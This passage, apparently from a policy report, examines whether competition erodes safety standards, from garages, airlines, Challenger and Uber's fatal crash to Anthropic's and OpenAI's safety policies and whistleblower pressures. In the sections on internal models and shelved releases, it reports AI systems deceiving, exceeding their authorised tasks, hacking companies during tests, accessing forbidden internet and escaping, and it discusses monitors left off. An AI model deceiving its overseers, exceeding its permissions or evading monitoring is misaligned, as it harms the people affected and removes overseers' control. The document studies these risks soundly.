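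Each additional rival mattered less than the one before, and the effect stopped growing after about the sixth. So the effect doesn't require many competitors. Bennett and colleagues also cite the case of credit rating agencies, a handful of large firms that rate how likely borrowers are to repay their bonds. The borrowers pay for these ratings. Becker and Milbourn found in 2011 that ratings rose and became less accurate after a third agency entered the market.

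Another of their examples shows how competitors can all behave worse without gaining an advantage. Some American transplant centres admitted patients to intensive care unnecessarily, because this moved them up the waiting list for a liver. Since rival centres did the same, the livers went to much the same patients as they would have if every centre had been honest.

Garages and rating agencies are unusual because they sell verdicts to the customers they are judging. An AI company is in a similar position only when its customers want less caution than the public does, for instance if they prefer a model that refuses fewer requests.

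### Airlines, where the evidence is mixed

Airlines and their passengers both have strong reasons to care about safety. *Profitability and Product Quality* (Rose, 1990) studied 35 large American airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that less profitable airlines went on to have more accidents. The link was strongest among the small and medium-sized airlines in the study. A struggling airline may put off maintenance, keep old aircraft for longer or train its crews less.

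This is only indirect evidence about competition, because Rose measured profits, and an airline can lose money for many reasons besides competition. The question mattered because the United States had recently let its airlines compete on price. Rose noted in a review of the subject that people feared the airlines' good safety record had depended on the old controls. But Rose's accident study didn't estimate how much deregulation had reduced profits, so it was not an argument for or against deregulation.

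A later study of 133 American airlines between 1990 and 2007 found a different pattern. According to BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates*, airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. For every 10% an airline's results were above or below its profit goal, an accident was 7% less likely. Managers who are close to a target may trim safety spending to reach it, perhaps without realising it. If this is right, the most dangerous competitor is one that could reach its goal with a small saving, much as the race models predict for close rivals.

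Airlines seldom advertise that they are safer than their rivals. Savage, an economist who studies transport safety, attributes this to market failures that leave little reward for offering a different level of safety. Airlines therefore differ little in safety. Government inspectors also set a minimum standard, which limits how far competition can push safety down.

### When competition makes firms more careful

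Competition can also punish carelessness, because customers can go elsewhere. A study described in CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are Corporate Misdeeds Deterred by Market Competition?* (2023) found that companies facing more competition tended to spend more on safety and have fewer injuries. They were also more likely to tie executives' pay to social and environmental goals. Companies that misbehaved later did worse in their markets, but the effect was significant only if they had strong competitors. The researchers conclude that competition deters misconduct.

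Thanassoulis (2022) shows theoretically that a market with many small firms need not be prone to misconduct if firms respond to a new competitor by specialising, or if the misconduct provokes an emotional reaction.

The results for garages and for companies in general are compatible, because competition gives customers more power in both cases. Most car owners want their car to pass, and they know at once whether it has. Customers who learn that a company has hurt its workers or broken the law may switch to a competitor. Competition should therefore improve the kinds of safety that customers value and can observe, and weaken precautions that delay a product or protect only other people.

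AI companies provide both protection against everyday failures, which customers notice, and protection against catastrophe, which customers can't easily assess.

### What role-playing exercises add

Some researchers have explored AI races by asking people to play governments and companies. In the best known of these exercises, Intelligence Rising, teams develop AI over several simulated years and negotiate with one another. After dozens of games, its organisers reported in *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin, Fox and Saeri, 2025) that races between teams were destabilising and that cooperation between countries was crucial for avoiding catastrophe.

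These games help researchers find problems that a simple model leaves out, such as a company and its government wanting different things, but they are weak evidence about real behaviour. The designers decide how dangerous it is to hurry, so a disaster after a race partly reflects the rules they wrote. The lessons come mainly from the organisers' observations, with no comparison group playing under less pressure. Players also know they will lose nothing if the simulated world ends, which could make them bolder than a real chief executive or more willing to try an idealistic agreement.

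### How far this applies to AI companies

The experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han resembles the AI race most closely in its rules. The biggest difference is its players, who were individuals with a few pounds at stake. A company makes decisions through managers, lawyers and safety staff, who may restrain one another or may each assume that someone else is being careful. The players also saw every move their rival made, whereas AI companies can't see which tests their rivals skipped, so they may be imitating recklessness they have only assumed.

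The study of biologists is the best evidence that competition makes skilled researchers rush. Frontier AI developers employ people with similar training and also gain from being first. But a poor protein structure harms hardly anyone, while an AI company that causes a disaster could face lawsuits and lose its customers. This gives the company more reason to be careful than a biologist has, though perhaps still less than the public would want.

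The garages and rating agencies show that competition can lower standards even when there are few firms and the law forbids what they are doing. But neither case is much help in estimating how large the effect would be in AI, where the pressure comes from investors and rival researchers as well as customers.

The airline results are the hardest to apply to AI. The average airline in Rose's data had more than one accident a year, including nonfatal ones, so managers, insurers and inspectors could see when standards were slipping. An AI developer could neglect its precautions against a catastrophe for years without visible consequences. Rose also found a weaker link between profits and accidents at large airlines, but size may not protect AI companies. The leading developers are enormous, but they spend so quickly that they depend on investors for more money, which could put them under the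 same kind of pressure as a small airline.

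## Have AI companies lowered their safety standards because of rivals?

The leading AI companies publish their rules for managing the worst risks from their models, so outsiders can see when those rules change. To show that competition weakened a rule, we would need evidence that a company lowered a standard because of what a rival had done or might do, and no other explanation could fit that evidence as well.

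Evidence that AI companies have lowered their safety standards because of rivals is hard to find. A company can weaken a written promise without changing what it does, or cut back its testing without changing its written policies. Outsiders learn a company's reasons mostly from its own statements, and a company would rather blame its rivals than its own desire for revenue.

Companies also lower standards for reasons with no obvious connection to competition, and Anthropic and OpenAI each did so in 2025 without citing rivals. In May, Anthropic decided that its security rules for models that could help amateurs make biological weapons need not protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. According to the change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, few employees could steal a model, and criminals were more likely to get dangerous help by bypassing the safeguards on a public one.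 Anthropic first put these rules into effect that month, so the change may also have made them easier to meet. In April, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) stopped covering political persuasion because, OpenAI said, it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage).

### Anthropic's promise to pause

The clearest case is a promise that Anthropic made in September 2023 and withdrew in February 2026. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), the last version to contain the promise, committed the company not to train or release a model that could cause a catastrophe without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. If those safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic could use temporary ones that were just as strong. If it had neither, it would withdraw the model or even delete its weights, the numbers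 that make up a trained model. It would also stop training any model that was at least as capable until its security was strong enough for such a model.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The table compares the two versions.

| | May 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a more dangerous model aren't ready | Anthropic pauses training or withdraws the model | Anthropic promises a delay only if it has a clear lead or its rivals have strong safeguards |
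| Preventing states from stealing a model that greatly speeds up AI research | Anthropic must achieve this | Anthropic recommends it to the industry and promises research on better security |
| Showing that the risk from a model with unintended goals is acceptable | Anthropic must do this once a model can replace an entry-level researcher | Anthropic recommends it to the industry |
| Reporting on risk | Anthropic publishes summaries when it releases a model | Anthropic also reports on overall risk every three to six months, including some models used only inside the company |

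The old promise already had an exception for competition, and *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces how it grew. In 2023 Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it could do so if any frontier developer was about to reach a dangerous level of capability without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic would then have had to acknowledge the danger and press the US government to regulate.

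Williams and Freund, of the AI policy think tank GovAI, describe the 2026 change as a shift in Anthropic's starting point. The company used to start from strong safeguards, which it could weaken if its rivals didn't match them. It now starts from weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if its rivals do the same or if it is clearly ahead.

Anthropic weakened a promise about future models but did not remove any safeguard it already had. Williams and Freund had doubted that the company would ever keep that promise, but they thought it made going ahead without adequate safeguards more embarrassing, and that embarrassment can restrain a company even if nobody fully believes its promise.

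Anthropic blamed a collective-action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models" and that unilateral promises made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as Futurism reported. But Anthropic also wrote that the situation it feared "has not yet arisen", so it was responding to what it expected rivals to do rather than to anything a particular rival had done. In the two-developer game, that expectation alone can make a developer go fast.

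Anthropic (2026) gave some other explanations when it announced the new policy. It said that its tests had been much less conclusive than it had hoped. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer show that the risk was low, but passing did not show that the risk was high either. A longer laboratory trial took so long that more powerful models were available before it ended. Anthropic also said that the political climate was hostile to regulation and that no company could build some of the safeguards alone. The research organisation RAND has described the security needed to stop the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

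Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, put even less weight on rivals. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post, Karnofsky said the main purpose was to correct design flaws. The old rules would have forced Anthropic to slow down or stop if it concluded that a model had crossed the next danger threshold. Karnofsky felt enormous pressure to conclude that models had not crossed it, but did not think the company had made unreasonable judgements. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of crossing such thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no way to be ready by then without pausing, perhaps for years, or prioritising security so heavily that the effect would be much the same.

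Karnofsky also wrote, "I don't think of the race to powerful AI as a coordination problem", although the policy attributes the change to a collective-action problem. He differs from the policy on what rivals would do. He believes that some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity, so Anthropic could not expect rivals to show the same restraint.

If Anthropic had had no rivals, the tests would still have been inconclusive and the strongest security would still have been out of reach, so the company would probably have needed to rewrite its rules anyway. But a pause would have done it much less harm. It would have lost revenue and perhaps the patience of its investors, but not its position among the leading developers. Karnofsky concedes that slowing down might be a good idea if the rest of the industry could be relied on to do the same. Competition therefore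 helps explain why Anthropic gave up the promise instead of preparing to keep it, but it does not explain all of the old policy's problems.

Under its new promises, Anthropic would act much like a player in an assurance game, who will be careful if the other player is. It will delay a highly capable model of its own if it has strong evidence that all rivals with such models have contained the risk of catastrophe, and the delay will last until its precautions match theirs. It will also delay if it has clear evidence that nobody else is about to build such a model. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition holds. Since the lead on Epoch AI's index has typically lasted about seven weeks, the company may rarely be far enough ahead for the second promise to apply.

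According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, many outsiders concluded that Anthropic had broken its word, and some now regard all such promises as worthless. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, said in Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows* that all the labs "succumb to the incentives" and that Anthropic was merely the most striking example. Williams and Freund came to see the change more favourably, because they preferred an honest policy to a promise the company would not keep. They still worried that other developers would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more about their risks.

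Anthropic has since softened the change a little. In April it added that it might pause in other circumstances too, and by July it said it "would strongly consider" doing so. No rival or regulator could hold the company to this statement of intent. Karnofsky had predicted that no frontier developer would slow down significantly on its own because of a policy like this. Anthropic's decision in November to delay a training run by at least six weeks is a weak test of that prediction, because six weeks may not count as significant.

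### OpenAI's exception for careless rivals

OpenAI promises not to release a model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement until it has safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. In April 2025 it said it may lower its safeguards in one of these areas if a rival develops or releases a system with High capability there without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm what the rival has done. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

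The argument for this exception is that safeguards achieve less when people can get around them by switching products. If a rival's model will already explain how to make a dangerous virus, a criminal can use that model when ChatGPT refuses. OpenAI would still have to pay for its filters, and they would still block some customers' harmless questions, but they would prevent little harm.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this part of the framework. As rivals become more careless, OpenAI can more easily show that a change adds little risk. OpenAI must remain more protective than the rival, but how far this lets its safeguards fall depends on the rival's own. If every developer had such an exception, a single careless company could lead all the others to weaken their safeguards until they were only slightly better than its own. OpenAI says it included the rule about remaining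 more protective to avoid a race to the bottom, and the rule would at least prevent two companies from repeatedly undercutting each other.

Rivals can also affect OpenAI's decisions even when it doesn't invoke the exception. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, judges whether the safeguards on a new model are sufficient, and it considers the risk that other companies' models already pose. A careless rival could therefore make the committee more lenient in an ordinary decision, and OpenAI's duty to announce an adjustment would not clearly apply.

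This case has the most explicit link to rivals, because OpenAI's rules include an exception based on their conduct. The exception shows only that OpenAI expected it might want weaker safeguards in some situation, whereas Anthropic actually gave up a promise. OpenAI still uses the framework alongside its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which covers its legal duties. An adjustment would lower only the standards that OpenAI sets for itself, since a rival's carelessness does not release it from the law.

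### Shorter tests before release

Changes in practice could be better evidence of lowered standards than changes in policy, but outsiders see less of them. In April 2025 The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since releasing GPT-4 two years earlier.

The length of a test is a poor measure of its quality, however. OpenAI said in its framework that it could now improve its models more often, partly because they had learned to reason at length, and that it needed automated tests to keep up. Specialists would carry out slower studies where necessary. Automated tests may find as much in a day as people find in a month, or they may miss a danger that nobody thought to include. Anthropic, by contrast, lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six in October 2024, because the frequent deadlines had left its staff too little time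 for thorough work.

Automation doesn't rule out competition as a cause, since rivalry may be one reason OpenAI wanted to release models more often. To separate the two, we would need to know whether testers asked for more time and, if managers refused, why.

These reports describe an earlier period. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the European Union have since begun to require frontier developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Developers also now release models that can do far more damage than those of 2025, so short testing carries a greater risk of a serious mistake. In 2026, much of the concern shifted to models that nobody outside the company can use.

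### Weaker protection inside the companies

At a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026, Alan Chan of GovAI warned that developers often run their most powerful models without the safeguards they give the public versions. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reported his view that many of these models had not had much safety testing and that companies' published tests may not represent how they use the models themselves. Chan was the lead author of a new paper on AI that speeds up its own development, and his co-authors included OpenAI's chief scientist and a co-founder of Anthropic.

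OpenAI and Anthropic had already admitted part of this. OpenAI did so after the break-in at Hugging Face, and Anthropic did so after its Claude models hacked three companies during tests. The Claude models were running without the monitoring used on public versions.

Developers have a good reason to switch off some safeguards during tests. To learn how much a model could help an attacker, they have to test a version that doesn't refuse, because a determined attacker may find a way past the refusals. OpenAI's framework requires this. But that reason doesn't apply to monitors, which can watch what a model does without making it less capable. The same framework requires OpenAI to protect against misaligned behaviour before it makes large-scale internal use of a model with High capability in cybersecurity. So OpenAI had recognised the danger of using such a model internally, though it might not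 count a test as internal use.

We can't easily call this a lowered standard, because we don't know that internal protections were ever better. Perhaps companies designed their rules around public release and were slow to adapt when models became able to cause damage before release. Competition could have made this worse, because customers can't see how a company monitors its unreleased models, so it wins no business by doing it well. Chan said that missing safeguards were "potentially a factor" in some recent incidents but did not link them to a specific one. The companies' admissions don't show that anyone left the monitors off to keep up with a rival.

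### Companies that accepted a cost

Competition between AI companies does not always override caution. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for release in October, after it fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) attributes this explanation to the company's safety chief, Saachi Jain. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

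This is good evidence that OpenAI's tests can stop a release, but it is less clear that OpenAI put safety ahead of its commercial interests. A model that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, particularly for businesses that want to let it work unsupervised. Another incident might also have hurt the company more than a late release. The decision came two months after the attack on Hugging Face, and Gioino reported that OpenAI had just disclosed another escape and paused training for the second time in three months.

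Despite the delay, OpenAI roughly matched Anthropic's best model on Epoch AI's index when it released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. OpenAI couldn't have known this would happen when it shelved the earlier model, but a company that releases new models every few weeks or months can skip one and still catch up. Skipping one release is a much smaller sacrifice than the long pause that Karnofsky thought Anthropic's old policy might require.

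The Chinese developer Moonshot gave up some performance to limit misuse of its model. Before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it removed material about cyberattacks from the training data. The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. Moonshot planned to let anyone download the model, so it could not rely on safeguards that only work on its own servers. Removing the knowledge was one of the few precautions that users could not simply switch off.

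Moonshot is behind the leading American companies and competes with other makers of downloadable models, yet it made its new model less dangerous than it could have been. Hacking skill is only a small part of what customers want, and in early December the model still led the downloadable models on a general index of AI progress, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026). The new model was still much better at hacking than the previous version, which had scored only 33% on the same hacking test.

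Rivals can also raise each other's standards. Within months of Anthropic's first policy, OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar ones, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies in all that have followed Anthropic. In its framework, OpenAI credits Anthropic for the idea of writing separate reports on a model's capabilities and its safeguards, and Meta for some of its criteria for choosing which dangers to track. But copying a type of report takes little effort, and doesn't show that a company would copy a safeguard that lost it customers.

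In May 2025, Anthropic added stronger filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons because it could no longer make a good enough case that the risk was low. The filters sometimes block harmless requests, which annoys customers. Karnofsky believes Anthropic would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very much like the old policy, because the work needed cooperation from many busy teams. This suggests that a written promise can protect safety work from commercial pressure, at least when the work is feasible and does not delay the next model for long.

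### What experts expect and companies disclose

These cases come from a handful of companies. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed a wider group of 272 AI experts in late 2025. They used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's ratings and reasons, and may then revise their answers. The survey had three rounds, and the experts rated the severity of risks within their own expertise.

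One of the 24 risks was "competitive dynamics", defined as developers or states racing for advantage in a way that makes them more likely to release unsafe systems. If organisations did no more than they were already doing, the experts expected this risk to cause harm with an average severity of 3.49 out of 5 by 2030. It tied for the highest severity in the study with two other risks: dangerous capabilities, and weapons and cyberattacks. The experts put the chance of competitive dynamics causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, at 16.6%, with a margin of error from about 12% to 22%.

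When the experts assumed that companies and governments would make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks, the figure fell to 7%. This is a larger proportional drop than for dangerous capabilities, where the figure fell from 21.5% to 12%. The experts may have thought racing was easier to control than the technology's capabilities. But Saeri and colleagues deliberately left the efforts vague, so one expert may have imagined a modest testing rule and another a treaty.

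The ratings measure specialists' fears and don't show whether companies have lowered their standards. The categories also overlap. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, competitive dynamics was not among the five most common answers, perhaps because people find it easier to worry about an attack than about the conditions that make one more likely.

In discussing their results, Saeri and colleagues blame the same market failure that Askell and colleagues described in 2019. The experts judged developers of general-purpose AI to be among those most responsible for dealing with the risks, and users and the public to be the most vulnerable. Bengio and colleagues' *International AI Safety Report* also blames competitive pressure. It reviews existing research, so it adds authority to this explanation but no new observations of what companies do when a rival gets ahead.

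Almost none of the 200 large companies studied in *Unmitigated?* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) acknowledged competitive dynamics as an AI risk. The paper examined 539 public documents from the world's 100 largest companies by market value and 100 drawn at random from the next 900. A language model found passages that acknowledged any of 24 AI risks, and people checked the results. About a third of the 100 largest companies acknowledged no AI risk. Among developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

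A company's silence about a risk is weak evidence, because it can recognise the risk without publishing it and has little reason to tell shareholders that it is hurrying. The sample also leaves out several leading developers whose shares were not publicly traded, including Anthropic, which has been unusually open about the pressure from rivals. Companies that mention competition may be more candid than the rest rather than more affected by it, so counting admissions would be a bad way to find out which developers have lowered their standards.

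### Evidence that could settle the question

The public record indicates that expectations about rivals helped persuade Anthropic to drop a promise and led OpenAI to reserve the right to relax its safeguards. It does not show that either company released a particular model with weaker safeguards because a rival was about to overtake it.

The best evidence would be a timeline of each release, showing how long the company planned to test the model, how long it tested it, which faults it knew about and when it learned of a rival's plans. If companies regularly shortened their tests after news of a rival's release, but not when no rival was close, competition would be the likely reason. The comparison would have to allow for automated testing and for differences between models, as Hill and Stein allowed for the difficulty of proteins. It would also have to include delayed and cancelled releases,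 since leaving them out would make every developer seem less cautious than it is.

Companies hold most of this information, but some of it may become public. If Anthropic decides that the risk from AI systems like its own is high and goes ahead partly because rivals pose similar dangers, its policy requires a board-approved report explaining how the comparison affected the decision. OpenAI would have to announce any use of its exception. California's lawsuit could reveal internal messages, and staff who resigned could describe their requests for more testing time and the answers they received.

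Pauses by one company offer another way to check whether competition limits safety testing, because they briefly reduce the pressure on its rivals. If rivals spend longer on testing while OpenAI or Anthropic is paused, fear of being overtaken was probably limiting their tests before. If they keep to the same schedule, they may already have been testing as much as they wanted to, or they may be using the time to catch up.

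## How do careers and company culture pass the pressure on to individuals?

Few people inside a company deal with its rivals directly. Competition usually reaches an engineer through a manager to please, a deadline to meet and perhaps shares in the company. The best-documented case in AI is the Uber crash that Zwetsloot and Dafoe discussed in 2019. They wrote nine months before the official investigation finished, and its report supports only part of their account.

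### What the car detected

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a modified Volvo that Uber was testing as a self-driving car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. An Uber employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The table is based on the reconstruction in the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

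| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected Herzberg, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle outside the car's path |
| 1.5 | It classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | It classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, and a one-second pause on braking began |
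| 0.2 | The pause ended, an alarm sounded and the car began to slow gently |
| 0.02 | The operator took the wheel, at 39 mph |

Each time the software reclassified Herzberg, it discarded its record of where she had been, so it never detected that she was crossing the road.

Uber had switched off Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The software could still brake hard, but only after a one-second pause that gave it time to confirm the hazard and the operator time to act. If hard braking could no longer prevent the crash by then, the car slowed gently instead of braking hard to make the crash less severe.

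When the pause began, the car was travelling at 43 mph and was about 22 metres from Herzberg. At the hardest braking the software allowed, it needed about 27 metres to stop. Without the pause, the car would still have hit her, but at a lower speed. The crash would have been avoided only if the software had recognised her path earlier or another safeguard had worked.

The early accounts were too simple. Business Insider reported that engineers had completely disabled the car's ability to brake hard, but investigators found otherwise. Zwetsloot and Dafoe wrote that the car had detected Herzberg early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. It had detected something early enough, but its software recognised the emergency too late for the car's own brakes to prevent the crash. A technical failure and a decision to remove safeguards both contributed.

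The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, because her phone had distracted her throughout the trip. An attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or soften it. The investigators also blamed Uber for assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators poorly and doing too little about people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that usually works. They traced these failures to an "inadequate safety culture", and also criticised Arizona's oversight. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions", according to Insurance Journal's *U.S. Safety Agency Faults Uber, Driver* (2019). Prosecutors charged only the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

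### A smooth ride for the new boss

Uber told the investigators that it added the pause because it worried that false alarms could make the car swerve or brake violently for no reason. This is a real safety concern, since a car that stops suddenly may be hit from behind.

Matousek and Bort reported another motive in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term*. Employees and internal documents indicated that Uber turned off emergency braking partly to impress its new chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, who was due to ride in one of the cars around April. Ars Technica (2018) added that engineers had been asked in a November 2017 document to think about "rider experience metrics".

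A smooth ride can conflict with safety because a self-driving car's software is never certain what it has seen. *Uber's quest for a "smoother ride" brought them down* gives the example of a car that cannot tell a cloud of leaves from a pedestrian. If it brakes for both, the ride is jerky. Engineers can make the ride smoother by having the car brake for fewer things, but it will then ignore some real hazards.

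Uber's explanation and the press's could both be true, because false alarms are dangerous on the road and embarrassing in a demonstration, and the same software change prevents them in both settings. The story about the ride relies on unnamed employees and on documents that only journalists saw. The NTSB's statement of probable cause mentions neither the ride nor Uber's rivals. We can be confident that Uber removed a layer of protection without fully replacing it, but we are less sure why it did so.

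Press accounts of Uber's self-driving unit, if accurate, show how market pressure can shape an engineer's decisions. Khosrowshahi was reportedly considering closing the unit because its market prospects were poor. The unit's head, Eric Meyhofer, wanted to show him impressive figures, such as miles driven, according to half a dozen employees who spoke to Business Insider. Meyhofer's engineers then had to produce a car that performed well. Matousek's *Uber employees were reportedly panicking* cites a New York Times report that Uber had also reduced the staff in each car from two to one, which worried some employees. Everyone in this chain was responding to somebody inside Uber, so an engineer could have made the choice that competition favoured without thinking about a competitor.

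Punishing people who object strengthens this pressure. One dismissed employee told Business Insider that he had lost his job for being "a squeaky wheel" about safety. This is only his account, but colleagues who believed it would have had a reason to keep quiet.

### How exceptions become the standard

Standards can also slip when nobody is preparing for a demonstration. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan asked why NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger on a cold morning in January 1986. Hot gas escaped past the rubber rings that sealed the joints of its booster rockets, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board.

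Many people assumed that managers had knowingly broken the safety rules to keep to the schedule. Vaughan found that they had largely followed the rules, but that over several years NASA and its contractor, Morton Thiokol, had come to accept damage that the original design did not allow. Vaughan called this the normalization of deviance. It happened through a sequence that repeated itself:

1. Engineers found a sign of danger. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage the rings, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that it had eroded one.
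2. They formally acknowledged that the risk was higher than they had thought.
3. They investigated. They identified a likely cause, and tests suggested that a ring could lose more material than this and still seal the joint. There was also a backup ring.
4. They officially accepted the damage as a tolerable risk.
5. The shuttle flew again and came back safely, which made the next exception easier to defend.

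The standard had changed from no damage to damage within a tested limit, and engineers compared each new case with what they had already accepted. In 1985 gas got past a main ring after a cold night. Later that year a main ring failed and its backup was damaged, but the flights continued. On the evening before Challenger's launch, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting for warmer weather. NASA managers challenged their evidence, and Thiokol's managers overruled the engineers.

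Small exceptions are hard to resist because each one looks minor, even as they add up. If each exception allows 10% more damage than the one before, the permitted damage more than doubles after eight. A run of successes is also less reassuring than it feels. Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. If every flight had carried a 4% chance of disaster, there would still have been a 38% chance that the first 24 all returned safely.

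Vaughan argued that the pressure to launch on time had become part of the culture. Engineers who wanted a delay had to prove that flying was unsafe, and they saw this as an ordinary technical standard. This makes the effect of competition harder to detect, because nobody has to feel hurried when making the decision. It also suggests that if the competition eased, the lower standard could persist until someone compared it with the original one.

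There are hints of the same process at AI companies. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, said that models' awareness of being tested had once been science fiction and was now "just a daily fact of working with these AIs". OpenAI's staff noticed their agents' forbidden internet access weeks before the break-in at Hugging Face. Either could be the sign of danger that begins Vaughan's sequence. But people can get used to a problem and still take it seriously, so to show that the rest of the sequence followed, we would need records of someone reviewing these signs and declaring them acceptable.

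### Shares and investors

Employees of AI companies receive much of their pay in shares, which normally vest, or become fully theirs, only after they have stayed for a certain time. This puts financial pressure on them even if no manager threatens them. Suppose an employee has been granted shares worth $4 million, half of which have vested. Resigning would cost $2 million. Staying and successfully arguing for a long delay could also be expensive, since a 5% fall in the company's value would cost the employee $200,000.

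Shares also give staff a reason to prevent failures that would damage the company, but they add little to the fear of a catastrophe that would kill the shareholders too. Vested shares that an employee can sell make it easier to leave. Axios noted in *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (Mills, 2026) that earlier researchers who resigned over safety had done so after years of work, presumably with their shares vested.

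A stock-market listing makes investors' expectations more pressing. Mills (2026), in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox*, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to list at valuations of several trillion dollars and were under pressure to keep improving their models to justify them. Those valuations would be at least double what each had recently been worth as a private company. Investors who buy at such a price are counting on rapid growth, so a delay that would once have reduced sales could now also lower the share price and the wealth of the company's staff. Anthropic's prospectus acknowledges existential risks, according to Radar Digital's *Yoshua Bengio warns of global experiment with AI*. But companies list risks partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, and a warning doesn't commit investors to accepting lower profits for the sake of safety.

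### Silence and legal protection

In May 2024 the journalist Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company, or risk losing shares that had already vested. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left that year because he doubted that OpenAI would behave responsibly, refused to sign and expected to lose most of his family's wealth. After the report, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and said the company had never taken back anyone's vested shares. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from them.

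The threat could work without being carried out. It also made it hard for outsiders to tell whether a person who left OpenAI and said nothing had no complaints or had signed.

The law now gives some protection to people who speak up. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects frontier developers' employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents. Their employer may not retaliate against them for reporting a danger or use contracts to stop them. To qualify, they must have reasonable cause to believe that the company is creating a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe or is breaking the act, and they must report it to the authorities or to someone suitable inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous channel for such reports. In the European Union, a general whistleblower law has covered breaches of the AI Act since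 August 2026.

These laws are better suited to reports of a concealed test result than to worries about speed. An employee who thinks the whole company is moving too fast may have no specific danger to report, and hurrying is not illegal in itself. SB 53 also does not protect someone who takes a concern straight to the press, and it can be hard to tell a warning from a leak. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) mentions reports that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

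### Who leaves and who stays

If the people most worried about a company's conduct are the most likely to quit, its culture can change even though nobody changes their mind. Suppose 40 of a company's 100 researchers are seriously worried. Each year a quarter of the worried ones resign, and the company replaces them with people who are not worried. After three years, only 17 worried researchers remain. People in meetings will then sound more confident, and the next person with doubts will find fewer allies.

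The economist Albert Hirschman argued in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) that people who dislike what an organisation is doing can leave or complain, and that those who care most about quality are often the first to leave. The organisation then loses the members who would have complained most effectively.

Coxon's career fits part of this description. According to Philbrick's *A new warning has us worried. Should we be?* (2026), he left OpenAI for Anthropic earlier in 2026 because of Anthropic's reputation for caring more about safety. After four months he left Anthropic and the AI industry. Coxon, who worked on the main training of new models, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives".

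Coxon's resignation is credible partly because it was costly. He left two months before any of his Anthropic shares vested, and his accusations could only hurt the value of the shares he still has in OpenAI. But his account is limited evidence that competition had already lowered standards, because he told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would, because "if you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also thought that excessive paranoia about OpenAI and China sometimes helped people at Anthropic justify pressing on.

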